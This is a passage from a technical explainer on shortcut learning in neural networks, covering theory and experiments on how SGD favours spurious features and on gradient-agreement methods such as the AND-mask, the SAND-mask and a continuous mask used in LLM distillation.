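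Training time depended little on $p$ up to about 0.8, then rose sharply. The factor $4p(1-p)$ falls smoothly, so it does not explain this threshold alone. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the shortcut's starting gradient exceeds the invariant feature's only above a certain $p$, and that neurons specialised in the shortcut are harder to retrain when $p$ is high. Even at $p=0.99$, the network eventually learned the invariant feature perfectly.

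Similar effects appear with images. In one test, the label depended on whether a picture showed a truck or a car, and each picture was paired with a second image that agreed with the label 95% of the time. The second image did the most harm when it was a handwritten zero or one, which are easy to tell apart, and less when it was a dress or a coat, which are harder to tell apart. Hard shortcuts can still do a lot of damage. When the task was to tell cats from dogs and the shortcut was a truck or a car, accuracy on balanced data fell from 85% to 69% (a fall in correlation with the correct label from 0.70 to 0.375). Networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, were much less sensitive to shortcuts.

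Sometimes the network learns both features at once. Qiu and colleagues saw this with "staircase" functions, which combine a single input, a product of two, a product of three and so on, so that learning the shorter products helps with the longer ones. This is a problem for methods such as Just Train Twice, which trains a first model briefly and treats its mistakes as the examples that contradict the shortcut. If the first model has already learned part of the invariant feature, its mistakes do not reliably identify those examples.

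Simplicity also depends on the rest of the training data. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* defines an easy example as one whose gradient points the same way as the gradients of many others. The starting weights matter too, since earlier experiments found special ones that made normally easy examples much harder to learn.

The task also doesn't have to be unusually difficult for the network to learn the shortcut first. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2021) lists five constraints that make it easy, in principle, to learn a rule that works in new environments. Qiu and colleagues report that their parity data satisfy all five, and the network still learned the shortcut first.

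### A proof for one kind of network

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) follow the whole process mathematically from the first step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a random batch of examples at each step.

Each example in their model is a list of $d$ inputs, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two inputs differ and −1 if they match, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). The third input is the shortcut, which equals the label on a share $p$ of the examples, and the remaining inputs are noise. The shortcut is linear, so the network can use it with a weight on that one input. XOR is harder because neither of the first two inputs predicts the label without the other.

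The network has two layers. Each hidden neuron takes a weighted sum of the inputs, replaces a negative result with zero (an operation called ReLU) and multiplies the result by an output weight. The prediction is the average of these values over all neurons. Training starts from small random weights and updates both layers.

A neuron can use the shortcut correctly only if its weight on the third input has the same sign as its output weight. Training brings the signs into line within about $\sqrt{\log d/d}\,/\eta$ steps, which becomes a very short time as $d$ grows. The shortcut weight $w$ then grows exponentially. If $v$ is the size of the neuron's weight on the XOR pattern and $\rho$ is the size of the neuron's starting weights, then, leaving out logarithmic factors, the changes at each step are roughly

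$$\Delta |w|\approx\eta\,(|w|+\rho),\qquad \Delta v\lesssim\eta\,\Big(v+\frac{\rho}{\sqrt d}\Big).$$

Both weights can grow at a similar percentage rate, but the constant term is $\sqrt d$ times larger for the shortcut, which gives it an early lead. With $d = 10{,}000$ inputs, the term is 100 times larger. After about $\log\log d/\eta$ steps, the network's predictions on typical examples depend on the shortcut alone.

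The last phase takes up most of the training time. During it, the shortcut weight changes by about $\eta\,w\,(p-q)$ per step, where $q$ is now the probability of the correct label on examples where the shortcut is right. Its growth slows as $q$ approaches $p$, the same limit that Qiu and colleagues found. Meanwhile, the XOR weight's growth rate shrinks exponentially as the network becomes more confident in the shortcut.

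LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that after about $\log d/\eta$ steps, with high probability and for some constant $C$,

$$\text{accuracy where the shortcut is right}\ \ge 1-d^{-C},\qquad \text{accuracy where it is wrong}\ \le d^{-C}.$$

As $d$ grows, the first accuracy tends to 1 and the second tends to 0, which is worse than guessing. An earlier proof showed that a similar network could learn XOR from about this many examples if there was no shortcut.

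The theorem assumes that the share of exceptions, $1-p$, shrinks faster than $1/\log d$ as the dimension $d$ grows. It also assumes large batches, a wide network and small starting weights. It describes the network after a fixed amount of training, so it does not rule out the network learning XOR later.

Simulations suggest that a network eventually learns XOR if exceptions to the shortcut are common enough. LaBonte and Muthukumar trained networks of ten neurons on data with 100 inputs. With 10% exceptions, the XOR weights stayed small in the run they show. With a larger share, the shortcut weights grew and then shrank, and several neurons learned XOR around step 500. Networks trained on enough exceptions eventually classified both the exceptions and the examples that fit the shortcut perfectly.

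They also analyse a simplified single neuron with a constant share of exceptions. Its shortcut weight settles at $\sqrt{\log(p/(1-p))}$, after which the XOR weight grows exponentially at a rate of

$$R=2p(1-p)\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The factor $2p(1-p)$ is the average weight from the earlier calculation. The logarithm appears because the neuron's output weight grew along with the shortcut and now also multiplies the gradient for XOR. With a step size of 0.05 and an initial XOR weight of 0.001, XOR would overtake the settled shortcut after about 370 steps at $p=0.9$, 1,700 at $p=0.99$ and 11,400 at $p=0.999$. We cannot predict a real network's training time from one idealised neuron, but the trend helps explain why the theorem requires exceptions to be so rare.

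Learning the invariant feature doesn't remove the shortcut. In the simulations of LaBonte and Muthukumar, some neurons specialised in XOR and others kept the shortcut. Qiu and colleagues saw the same division. The shortcut faded during later training at $p=0.6$ but persisted at high $p$, even with a penalty on large weights. They explain that some weight on the shortcut still lowers the pooled loss as long as the model's predictions from the invariant feature are less than fully confident. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data removed most of this weight. In the parity task, the average weight on neurons for the invariant feature rose from 1.6 to 57 times the average weight on neurons for the shortcut.

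### Memorising the exceptions

In these simulations, and in the experiments where the invariant feature eventually dominated, the network received new examples at every step. It had little opportunity to memorise exceptions to the shortcut, so new exceptions kept providing a gradient towards the invariant feature. Most real training sets are finite, which makes memorising possible.

Lopez-Paz's hypothesis from the first section, that models simplify and memorise, describes this situation. The logistic loss puts strong pressure on the model to correct the exceptions. Lopez-Paz calculates that a confident mistake, with a probability of 0.01 for the correct label, has a loss of 4.6, while a hesitant one, with a probability of 0.49, has a loss of only 0.71. The model could correct the confident mistakes either by learning the invariant feature or by memorising those examples.

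In the first calculation, exceptions provide half of the remaining gradient towards the invariant feature, and they are the only examples that push against the shortcut. If the network memorises them, their weights fall towards zero. The shortcut can then keep growing until the weights of the other examples are also close to zero, which leaves almost no gradient towards the invariant feature.

A related theorem supports part of the hypothesis. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa et al., 2020) proves that, of all the solutions that classify every training example correctly, the one with the smallest weights memorises only a small fraction of the examples on which the shortcut is right.

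Qiu and colleagues also found that the networks did worse with limited data. With 20,000 parity examples, many runs ended poorly correlated with the invariant feature, and the outcome depended heavily on the random starting weights. This fits the hypothesis, but a small dataset also makes a high-degree parity harder to learn, so these results do not show that memorised exceptions caused the failures.

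### When speed and invariance conflict

Starvation can also protect the invariant feature if the model learns it first. Suppose that the feature predicts the label perfectly and already gives the correct label a probability $q$ on every example. All examples then have the same weight, $1-q$, and the net push towards the shortcut is

$$p(1-q)-(1-p)(1-q)=(2p-1)(1-q).$$

At $p=0.9$, this falls from 0.4 before training to 0.008 when $q=0.99$. A model that lowers its loss quickly in this way is unlikely to learn the shortcut, so speed and invariance do not conflict.

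Convergence speed and invariance conflict when the shortcut is easier to learn than the invariant feature. A short training run may then learn only the shortcut, while a longer one may also learn the invariant feature if the training data keeps supplying exceptions to the shortcut that the model has not memorised. How long this takes depends mainly on how much simpler the shortcut is and how rarely it fails.

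More training does not help if the pooled loss is lowest for a model that uses the shortcut. The regression in the first section was such a case. Qiu and colleagues, like LaBonte and Muthukumar, avoid this case by making the invariant feature a perfect predictor.

Both papers also study one mixed distribution without environment labels, so the training algorithm has no environments to compare. The two countries in the cow example show what labels could add. A model that has learned only colour from the pooled data gives probability 0.85 to the label that colour indicates. If the animal's shape always identifies it, the pushes on the two features are as follows, with a positive number meaning that the model should rely on the feature more:

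| Photographs | Push on colour | Push on shape |
|---|---|---|
| Country with 80% agreement | 0.12 − 0.17 = −0.05 | 0.12 + 0.17 = 0.29 |
| Country with 90% agreement | 0.135 − 0.085 = +0.05 | 0.135 + 0.085 = 0.22 |
| Average | 0 | 0.255 |

The colour gradients from the two countries average to zero because they point in opposite directions, but both countries' gradients increase the model's reliance on shape. As in the previous section, the colour gradients differ between countries only after the model has started to rely on colour.

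## What happens if only the gradient components that environments agree on are kept?

If training updates only the parameters whose gradients have the same sign in enough environments, patterns that help in just a few environments lose most of their influence on the model. This does not filter out a shortcut that produces gradients of the same sign in every environment. Training is also slower and can stop while the pooled loss is still high.

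### From the geometric mean to the AND-mask

Besides the trouble with opposite signs, zero gradients and Adam's rescaling, the geometric mean of the environments' gradients is prone to rounding errors because it multiplies many small numbers. A program has to use logarithms to avoid these errors, which takes longer.

The AND-mask that Parascandolo and colleagues use instead sets a component of the ordinary average gradient to zero if too few environments agree on its sign. A threshold $\tau$ between 0 and 1 controls how much disagreement is acceptable. For parameter $j$, the mask is

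$$[m_\tau]_j=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if }\ \big|\sum_{e}\operatorname{sign}\big([\nabla L_e]_j\big)\big|\ \ge\ \tau E\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where the sign is +1, −1 or 0. If none of the gradients is zero, at least $E(1+\tau)/2$ environments must share a sign. With ten environments, that means all ten at $\tau=1$ and eight at $\tau=0.6$. Setting $\tau=0$ gives plain averaging.

One training step works like this:

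1. Compute the gradient of each environment's loss separately.
2. For each parameter, add up the signs of these gradients and compare the size of the sum with $\tau E$.
3. Average the gradients, and set every component that fails the comparison to zero.
4. Optionally, enlarge the components that remain, to make up for the ones that have gone.
5. Pass the result to the optimiser, such as gradient descent or Adam.

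For gradient descent without step 4, the update is

$$\theta^{k+1}=\theta^k-\eta\; m_\tau(\theta^k)\odot\nabla L(\theta^k),$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying component by component. Step 4 multiplies the surviving components in each layer of the network by the number of components in that layer divided by the number of survivors. If 50 of a layer's 1,000 components survive, their gradients grow twentyfold. Parascandolo and colleagues found that this helped in several experiments, but they suspected that very large layers might need something milder.

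In the earlier model of two chess books, the first gradients for chess knowledge, arrows and notes are $(-1,-3,0)$ in one book and $(-1,0,-3)$ in the other. At $\tau=1$ the mask keeps only the first component, so the model learns chess. At $\tau=0.5$ it keeps all three, because the signs for arrows and for notes each sum to −1, and the absolute value of that sum meets the threshold $\tau E=1$. With a threshold this loose, the model can again learn the patchwork solution.

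### Treating each photograph as an environment

The mask helps much less in the example of cows on grass. In the earlier model with a single weight on colour, training with the mask stops at a weight of 0.6, where the two countries' gradients begin to conflict. The geometric mean stops at the same point, and averaging reaches only slightly higher, 0.7.

Parascandolo and colleagues argue that a second country should not be necessary, because we can treat every photograph as its own environment. Grass is missing from some photographs of cows, but the cow is in all of them. In the same one-weight model, before training, every photograph on which a feature is right pushes its weight up, and every other photograph pushes it down. A feature that is right on a share $p$ of the photographs therefore has an agreement score of

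$$\frac1E\Big|\sum_e\operatorname{sign}\big([\nabla L_e]_j\big)\Big|=|2p-1|.$$

Across the two countries combined, colour gives the correct label for 85% of the photographs and scores 0.7, while the animal's shape scores 1. A threshold of 0.8 would block colour and keep shape.

Parascandolo and colleagues acknowledge that this standard is strict. If some photographs labelled "cow" contain no cow, the mask may start to discard the features of cows too. With 10% of the labels wrong, shape would score only 0.8, the same as a shortcut that matches the label on 90% of the photographs. A mask based only on how often each feature matches the label cannot distinguish a reliable shortcut from an invariant feature with noisy labels.

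### The masked gradient shrinks, but the loss may stay high

The first of two theoretical guarantees for the AND-mask follows from the descent lemma. If the step size is at most $1/K$, where $K$ limits how quickly the gradient can change, then each masked step satisfies

$$L(\theta^{k+1})\le L(\theta^k)-\frac{\eta}{2}\,\big\|m_\tau\odot\nabla L(\theta^k)\big\|^2.$$

The pooled loss therefore never rises. It cannot fall below zero either, so all the decreases together cannot exceed the initial loss $L(\theta^0)$. It follows that at least one of the first $k$ steps must have had a small masked gradient:

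$$\min_{i<k}\big\|m_\tau\odot\nabla L(\theta^i)\big\|^2\le\frac{2L(\theta^0)}{\eta k}.$$

Taking ten times as many steps makes this bound ten times smaller. The first inequality also shows how much the mask weakens the guarantee, because plain averaging satisfies the same inequality with the whole gradient in place of the masked one. At the first step with the chess books, the squared length is 5.5 for the whole gradient and 1 for the masked one.

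The masked gradient can be small even where the loss is not, because it is zero wherever the mask blocks every component. For example, the losses $L_A=\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$ and $L_B=\tfrac12(\theta+1)^2$ have gradients of opposite sign everywhere between −1 and 1. With $\tau=1$ and small steps, training stops near 1 if it starts at 3 and near −1 if it starts at −3. The pooled loss is about 1 at both points. Plain averaging reaches $\theta=0$ from either start, and the pooled loss there is 0.5.

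The proof covers gradient descent on the full dataset, but not Adam or momentum, which adds part of the previous steps' movement to each new step. It may also fail with the rescaling in step 4, because multiplying the gradient by 20 has the same effect as multiplying the step size by 20, which can push it above $1/K$.

### How much noise gets through

The second guarantee concerns gradients that contain no shared pattern at all. Suppose each environment's gradient for a parameter is an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1. Averaging leaves noise with a mean square of $1/E$. The AND-mask lets the component through with probability

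$$\Pr\big([m_\tau]_j=1\big)=2\left(\tfrac12\right)^{E}\sum_{u=t}^{E}\binom{E}{u},$$

where $t$ is the number of matching signs that the threshold requires. If all the environments must agree, this is $2^{1-E}$. With three environments, there are eight equally likely combinations of signs, and two of them are unanimous, so the chance is 1/4.

Parascandolo and colleagues prove that, for normally distributed gradients, the noise falls exponentially as environments are added. For full agreement, the exact mean square of the masked noise is $2^{1-E}\big[\tfrac1E+(1-\tfrac1E)\tfrac2\pi\big]$, which gives these values:

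| Environments | Chance of passing full agreement | Noise after averaging | Noise after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 4 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 1 in 512 | 0.10 | 0.0013 |
| 32 | about 5 in 10 billion | 0.031 | 0.0000000003 |

The mask filters very strongly with 32 environments but weakly with three, where it removes less than half of the noise that remains after averaging.

Requiring full agreement also blocks useful gradients when they are noisy. Suppose an invariant feature's gradient has the right sign in each environment with probability 0.9, because each batch contains only a few examples. All 32 environments then agree on only about 3% of steps. At $\tau=0.6$, which requires 26 matching signs out of 32, the invariant feature passes on about 96% of steps, and a random component passes on about one in 1,900. A threshold below 1 can therefore speed up training considerably without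 letting in much noise.

None of this protects against a shortcut that all the environments share. Its gradients are neither random nor independent, so adding more environments of the same kind does not help remove it.

### Learning spirals instead of shortcuts

Parascandolo and colleagues first tested the mask in 2020 on an artificial task with an invariant feature that was hard to learn and a shortcut that was easy to learn. Each example had 34 inputs. Two gave the example's position on one of two interlocking spirals, one for each class, and the spirals were the same in every environment. The other 32 inputs were the shortcut. Each environment had its own random vector for them, which was unchanged for one class and had its sign flipped for the other.

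The training set had 32 environments with 1,280 examples each. A single weighted sum of the shortcut inputs can separate the classes in all of them, because 32 random vectors in 32 dimensions are almost certainly linearly independent. This solution is simple, fast to learn, and makes no errors on new examples from the same environments, but it combines shortcuts that each work in only one environment. In the out-of-distribution test, every example had new random shortcut inputs, so only a model that had learned the spirals could do better than chance.

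The comparison included standard networks with common regularisation, such as penalties on large weights and dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. It also included two methods that use the environment labels: domain-adversarial training, which is designed to remove information about the environment from the network's internal features, and invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which searches for features on which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. Only the AND-mask reached perfect test accuracy. Its best settings required full agreement between environments and included a small penalty on large weights, which helped suppress neurons that happened to respond to the shortcuts at the start of training.

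The standard networks did no better than chance, and neither did domain-adversarial training, because a network can make the environments look alike using the shortcuts alone. When Parascandolo and colleagues varied the number of environments, plain averaging first succeeded at 1,024. A perfect linear shortcut should have disappeared with far fewer environments. With 64 random vectors in 32 dimensions, the chance that one exists is only a half, and with 128 it is practically zero. Presumably the networks found curved boundaries, or rules that worked in most of the environments.

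Parascandolo and colleagues also measured how the mask changed the gradients of an untrained network. They shuffled the spiral inputs among the examples to isolate the gradient due to the shortcuts, and shuffled the shortcut inputs to isolate the gradient due to the spirals. The ordinary average correlated at about 0.4 with the spiral gradient, but the shortcut gradient was stronger. As they raised the threshold, the shortcuts contributed less, and when nearly all environments had to agree, most of the remaining components carried information about the spirals. A reversed mask, which kept only components with conflicting signs, had the opposite effect.

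The comparison may have been unfair to plain averaging, however. To save computation, Parascandolo and colleagues stopped any trial whose training accuracy exceeded 97% while its test accuracy was below 60%. If a network learned the shortcuts first, this rule would have stopped it before it could learn the spirals.

Shahtalebi, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2021), in *SAND-mask*, repeated the test with 16 environments and two ways of choosing the settings, such as the step size:

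| Method | Settings chosen on training environments | Settings chosen on the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 45.8% | 94.2% |
| IRM | 54.7% | 89.0% |
| AND-mask | 88.0% | 97.3% |

So plain averaging can learn the spirals, but you can't tell from its accuracy on the training environments which settings make it do so. The AND-mask's main advantage here is that it works without that information. The first column matters more because in practice nobody has the test environment in advance.

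### Random and wrong labels

The second set of experiments used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. The photographs have no natural division into environments, so Parascandolo and colleagues treated each one in a batch of 80 as its own environment. They first replaced all the labels with random ones. A standard network memorised the random labels almost perfectly, but a network trained with even a slightly raised threshold did not. With the original labels, both networks learned and could classify new photographs.

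Higher thresholds made it harder to fit the correct labels. As the threshold rose, accuracy fell faster on the training photographs than on the test photographs, until the two accuracies were equal. We would expect this if the mask removes memorised details before it removes patterns common to many images.

In a second experiment, they shuffled only 25% of the labels. The standard network's test accuracy peaked early and then declined as it memorised the wrong labels. The masked network improved slowly but steadily. On the mislabelled photographs, its predictions matched the wrong labels less often than chance, because it usually predicted the correct class. It worked best with a learning rate (step size) of 0.005, five times the best rate for the standard network, probably because larger steps made up for the missing gradients.

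The best threshold in this experiment was 0.2, so 48 of the 80 photographs had to agree on a sign. A component with random signs passes this test about 9% of the time, so the mask weakens memorisation without blocking it. By the formula $|2p-1|$, a shortcut passes at the start of training if it is right on at least 60% of the photographs. The experiments are good evidence that the mask discourages memorisation, but the same threshold would not stop a model from using grass to recognise cows.

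### Checking agreement over time

The third experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which the player jumps over obstacles and enemies to collect a coin. A program generates the levels, which differ in layout and appearance but follow the same rules. Parascandolo and colleagues trained an expert player on the full range of levels, then trained a second network to imitate its choices. They trained the second network on 1,000 game states from each of 64 levels and tested it on one state from each of 2,000 new levels.

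Comparing all 64 levels at every step was impractical. Counting signs takes little computation in principle, but common software for neural networks adds up the gradients within a batch before a program can inspect them separately. Instead, each batch came from one level, and the algorithm kept a running average $a$ of the signs for each parameter:

$$a\leftarrow\beta a+(1-\beta)\operatorname{sign}(g)$$

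Here $g$ is the gradient from the current batch and $\beta$ sets how long earlier batches influence the average. The optimiser then applies the usual Adam update only to parameters with $|a|\ge\tau$.

The best run had $\beta=0.79$ and $\tau=0.36$. If a parameter's gradients have had the same sign for a long time, $a$ is close to 1. One opposite sign lowers it to 0.58, and the parameter keeps moving. A second lowers it to 0.25, which blocks the parameter. If the opposite signs continue, the fifth brings $a$ to about −0.39, and the parameter can move again. In the five best runs, $\beta$ lay between 0.65 and 0.86, so $a$ mostly reflected the last three to seven batches and measured agreement among a handful of recent levels rather than all 64.

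Parascandolo and colleagues tried 1,024 combinations of settings with the mask and another 1,024 with ordinary Adam. The ten best runs with the mask reached lower test losses than the ten best without it. This is evidence that the mask helps on new levels, but the loss measures how closely the network imitates the expert, and they did not report how well it plays.

Some optimizers still check whether gradients agree over time, mostly to make training more stable. *Cautious Optimizers* (2024) introduced a method that updates a parameter only if the proposed update has the same sign as the current gradient. It then enlarges the remaining updates, much as step 4 of the AND-mask does. *On Surprising Effectiveness of Masking Updates in Adaptive Optimizers* (2026) describes Magma, which compares past and current gradients for whole blocks of parameters and shrinks a block's update when its gradients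 disagree.

These newer methods compare successive batches. If every batch comes from the same mixture of environments, the gradient toward a shortcut that helps on the mixture has a consistent sign, so the check does not remove it. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) also warns that a sign change may only reflect noise, and recommends recording how many components remain active and how large the masked update is. The same measurements would show whether an AND-mask has stopped most of a network from learning.

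### Dead zones

Parascandolo and colleagues wrote that the AND-mask is "unlikely to be a practical algorithm for all applications", and later tests found several reasons for this.

Shahtalebi and colleagues use the term "dead zones" for regions where disagreement blocks movement. If the signs in $E$ environments are random and $\tau=1$, a component is blocked with probability

$$\frac{2^E-2}{2^E},$$

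which is 75% for three environments and 99.8% for ten. This is the noise calculation seen from the other side. Blocking so many components is desirable if their gradients are only noise, but a network may also have to cross such a region to reach an invariant solution.

In an example with two parameters, both environments have a shallow minimum in the same place. Elsewhere, environment A has a deep minimum where environment B has a low peak, so the average of the two losses has a false minimum there. The AND-mask avoids the false minimum but creates a large area around it in which the parameters do not move. If training starts inside that area, it never reaches the shared minimum.

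Momentum can carry a parameter across a dead zone, because the optimiser keeps moving in the direction that the environments agreed on a few steps earlier. Shahtalebi and colleagues found that the mask's accuracy on the spirals depended strongly on momentum, and that training without momentum failed. Momentum can't carry parameters across dead zones in the CoinRun version, because that version applies the mask after calculating the momentum.

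Counting signs also gives tiny gradients as much influence as large ones. If three environments must all agree, gradients of 5, 5 and −0.001 block a parameter's update, while gradients of 0.001 in all three allow it. A little noise can flip the sign of the smallest gradient and change the decision. In the spiral experiments, added noise lowered the mask's accuracy, and the results varied with the random starting weights. Shahtalebi and colleagues propose the SAND-mask as a remedy, replacing the all-or-nothing decision with a gradual one.

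The mask also cannot stop training at the right moment. It filters the updates but leaves the pooled loss unchanged, so as long as that loss is high, training keeps adjusting the model to lower it. Shahtalebi and colleagues warn that this can spoil a model that has already learned the invariant pattern.

### Dependence on the choice of parameters

The AND-mask checks the sign of each parameter's gradient separately, so which components it keeps depends on how the parameters represent the features. Suppose a model has one weight for an invariant feature and one for a shortcut, with gradients of $(1,3)$ in environment A and $(1,-2)$ in B. If the mask requires the signs to match in every environment, it keeps the first component and removes the second.

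Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees makes each new parameter a mixture of the two old ones, and the same gradients become $(2.8,-1.4)$ and $(-0.7,2.1)$. The signs now differ in both components, so the mask blocks the whole update, including the movement towards the invariant feature. Plain gradient descent would take the same step in either coordinate system.

In *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*, Aubin, Słowik and colleagues (2021) found this weakness in practice. They built three small linear problems and a rotated copy of each. Each problem had five invariant inputs, five shortcut inputs and three environments. They chose all settings using the training environments. In the test data, they shuffled the shortcut inputs among the examples, so relying on them caused errors.

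One problem was a regression like the one in the first section, in which some inputs cause the target and others are effects of it. The AND-mask had an average squared error of 10.6, close to the 10.4 of a model trained with useless shortcuts, while plain averaging had 13.4. Rotating the inputs raised the mask's error only to 11.2.

On a linear version of the spirals, the mask misclassified 34% of the test examples and plain averaging 48%, but the mask's error rose to 47% when the inputs were rotated. With about six environments, the mask nearly solved the unrotated problem but still failed on the rotated one. IRM also improved with more environments, and rotation did not affect it.

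The third problem imitated cows and camels. The background matched the animal in 95%, 97% and 99% of the examples in the three environments, and the inputs describing the animal were a hundred times weaker than those describing the background. The mask misclassified about 44% of the test examples, compared with 42% for plain averaging. None of the tested methods solved this problem. The mask's result fits the calculation with two countries. The background predicts the label in the same direction in all three environments, so its gradients agree at the start of training.

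A neural network's parameters are usually closer to the rotated case, since one weight can affect many features. The mask can still work in a network, as it did on the original spirals, but an invariant feature is not guaranteed to have its own parameters.

### The cost in speed

Research on federated learning has directly measured how much the mask slows training. In this setting, clients such as phones or hospitals train on their own data, and a central server combines their updates without seeing the data. Each client naturally serves as a training environment, and the number of rounds matters because communication takes time and bandwidth.

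In *Gradient Masked Averaging for Federated Learning*, Tenison, Sreeramadas and colleagues (2022) compared the AND-mask with plain averaging on handwritten digits, giving each client a different mix of digits. The mask reached a higher final test accuracy but needed more rounds to do so. They judged the improvement too small to justify the extra rounds and developed a softer mask.

They also prove a bound that connects speed with the share of components that get through. Let $\alpha$ be the smallest probability with which any component passes the mask. After $T$ rounds, leaving out constants, the average squared length of the full gradient is at most about

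$$\frac{1}{\alpha\sqrt T}+\frac{1}{\alpha^2T}.$$

If $\alpha$ halves, keeping the same bound takes four times as many rounds. If only a tenth of the components pass, it takes a hundred times as many as with no mask. This guarantee concerns the full gradient, unlike the first guarantee of Parascandolo and colleagues, so it rules out training stopping early just because the mask has blocked everything. But it assumes that components pass at random and that each has some chance of passing, and a dead zone violates both assumptions. Tenison and colleagues describe the proof as a sanity check. The guarantee is an upper bound, so training may slow down less than it implies.

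In another of their experiments, ten clients held photographs of clothing, and only two took part in each round. With two clients, the softer mask is nearly the same as the AND-mask, because the signs either agree or cancel. Tenison and colleagues compared the effect of a single round in three trials. Compared with plain averaging, the mask lowered average accuracy from 89.6% to 86.7% on the two clients that took part and raised it from 71.6% to 75.8% on the other eight.

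## Can agreement be rewarded without blocking updates?

A training rule can reward agreement without blocking updates by shrinking a disputed gradient component instead of deleting it, adding a term to the loss that favours matching gradients, or adjusting conflicting gradients before averaging them. Several of these rules have no dead zones, but nearly all of them still let the model learn a shortcut that helps in every training environment.

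In the earlier model of cows on grass, the single weight $w$ on the colour of the ground has gradients of $w-0.6$ and $w-0.8$ in the two countries. Plain averaging ends at $w=0.7$ and the AND-mask at $w=0.6$, while a model that did not use the shortcut would have $w=0$.

### Weighing size as well as sign

With the AND-mask, one tiny gradient of the wrong sign can block a whole component. Shahtalebi and colleagues designed the SAND-mask ("smoothed AND") to soften that decision. It multiplies component $j$ of the average gradient by the weight

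$$m_j=\max\left(0,\ \tanh\left[\frac{1}{\sigma_j^2}\left(\left|\frac1E\sum_e\operatorname{sign}\big([\nabla L_e]_j\big)\right|-\tau\right)\right]\right),\qquad \sigma_j^2=\frac{\operatorname{var}_e\big([\nabla L_e]_j\big)}{\operatorname{avg}_e\big([\nabla L_e]_j\big)^2}.$$

The inner bracket measures how far the agreement in sign exceeds the threshold $\tau$. Dividing by $\sigma_j^2$ gives a component more weight when its gradients are similar in size, and tanh levels off at 1. For gradients of 5, 5 and −0.001, the AND-mask blocks the component at $\tau=1$ and keeps all of it at $\tau=0.2$. The SAND-mask keeps about a quarter of it at $\tau=0.2$.

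The weight is positive only if the agreement exceeds $\tau$, so the SAND-mask never updates a component that the AND-mask would block at the same threshold. It reduces dead zones by making a lower threshold safer, since comparing sizes also provides some filtering. The threshold must stay below 1, because at $\tau=1$ the bracket is zero even when all signs agree.

In Shahtalebi and colleagues' plots of their two-environment example, paths under the SAND-mask cross the AND-mask's dead zone and reach the shared minimum. The printed formula cannot produce this result, because two gradients of opposite sign have an average sign of zero, which makes the weight zero at any threshold. The plots presumably come from a different version of the mask. The formula can help with three or more environments, since a threshold below ⅓ allows an update at reduced weight when two of three environments agree.

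The SAND-mask also slows components on which all the signs agree. At $\tau=0.9$, a component with unanimous signs and $\sigma^2=1$ gets a weight of about 0.1, so it moves a tenth as fast. Shahtalebi and colleagues want this slowdown because they expect it to keep the model from becoming overconfident in shortcuts. They also want to replace a common schedule that starts with plain averaging and adds a penalty later. It is difficult to choose the switching step without test data, whereas the SAND-mask adjusts each parameter's weight as its gradients agree more.

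On the spirals, the SAND-mask reached only 49.2% with settings chosen on the training environments, compared with 88.0% for the AND-mask. The AND-mask had done best there when it required full agreement. The SAND-mask can require full agreement only with a threshold close to 1, where its weights are small, which may partly explain the gap. Shahtalebi and colleagues do not explain the result.

### A continuous mask for language models

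Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, ignore signs altogether. They multiply each component of the average gradient by

$$M_j=\exp(-\kappa V_j),\qquad V_j=\frac1E\sum_e\big([\nabla L_e]_j-[\nabla L]_j\big)^2,$$

where $V_j$ is the variance of that component across environments and $\kappa$ sets how strictly the mask treats disagreement. At $\kappa=0$ this is plain averaging. Cheng and colleagues say that a large $\kappa$ approaches the AND-mask, but a few pairs of gradients show that it does not:

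| Gradients in two environments | AND-mask, τ = 1 | SAND-mask, τ = 0.5 | Continuous mask, κ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 and 1 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| 9 and 1 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.0003 |
| 3 and −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 0.3 and −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.98 |

The continuous mask nearly removes a component with gradients of 9 and 1, which agree in sign, because they differ in size. It barely changes a component with gradients of 0.3 and −0.1, which conflict, because both are small. As $\kappa$ grows, every mask weight with $V_j>0$ tends to zero, so the mask eventually keeps only components whose gradients are identical in all environments.

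The last two rows differ only in scale, which matters in a large network. Suppose the gradient of a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has length 1, spread evenly over its entries. Each entry is then about 0.0002, and at $\kappa=0.5$ every mask weight is practically 1. For the mask to have any effect, the gradients must be much larger than this, or the program must rescale the variances in a way the paper does not describe.

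When gradients are bounded, the weight never reaches zero, so there are no dead zones. But the masked update is then zero only where the average gradient is zero, so training with the mask can stop only where plain averaging could also stop. If there are several minima, the mask may lead to a different one than plain averaging would. In the cow model, $V$ is 0.01 for every $w$, so the mask slows training by half a percent, and training still ends at $w=0.7$.

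Cheng and colleagues applied the mask to distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from worked solutions written by a large "teacher". A student that has learned some arithmetic from problems about dollars may fail when the same arithmetic appears in a problem about drug doses. They built their environments to expose this:

1. The teacher, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, reduced each of 50,000 problems to a graph of its logical steps.
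2. It then wrote a new problem with the same graph in each of four domains: mathematics, medicine, law and science.
3. A filter removed groups whose logic or number of steps did not match, which left 39,000 groups and 156,000 problems with solutions.
4. During training, the student's gradients on the four versions served as the gradients of four environments.

The researchers trained the student, Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2-7B, with LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that freezes each weight matrix and learns a correction $AB$, the product of two thin matrices. For each domain, they calculated how a step on $A$ and $B$ would change the full matrix. They then applied the mask to the average of those changes and split the result back into two thin factors.

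They tested the student on ARB, a set of graduate-level problems, after withholding its law and biology questions from training. Their main result is an accuracy of 79.4%, compared with 65.1% for ordinary fine-tuning. The variants they tried show where the gain came from:

| Training run | Accuracy on ARB |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.1% |
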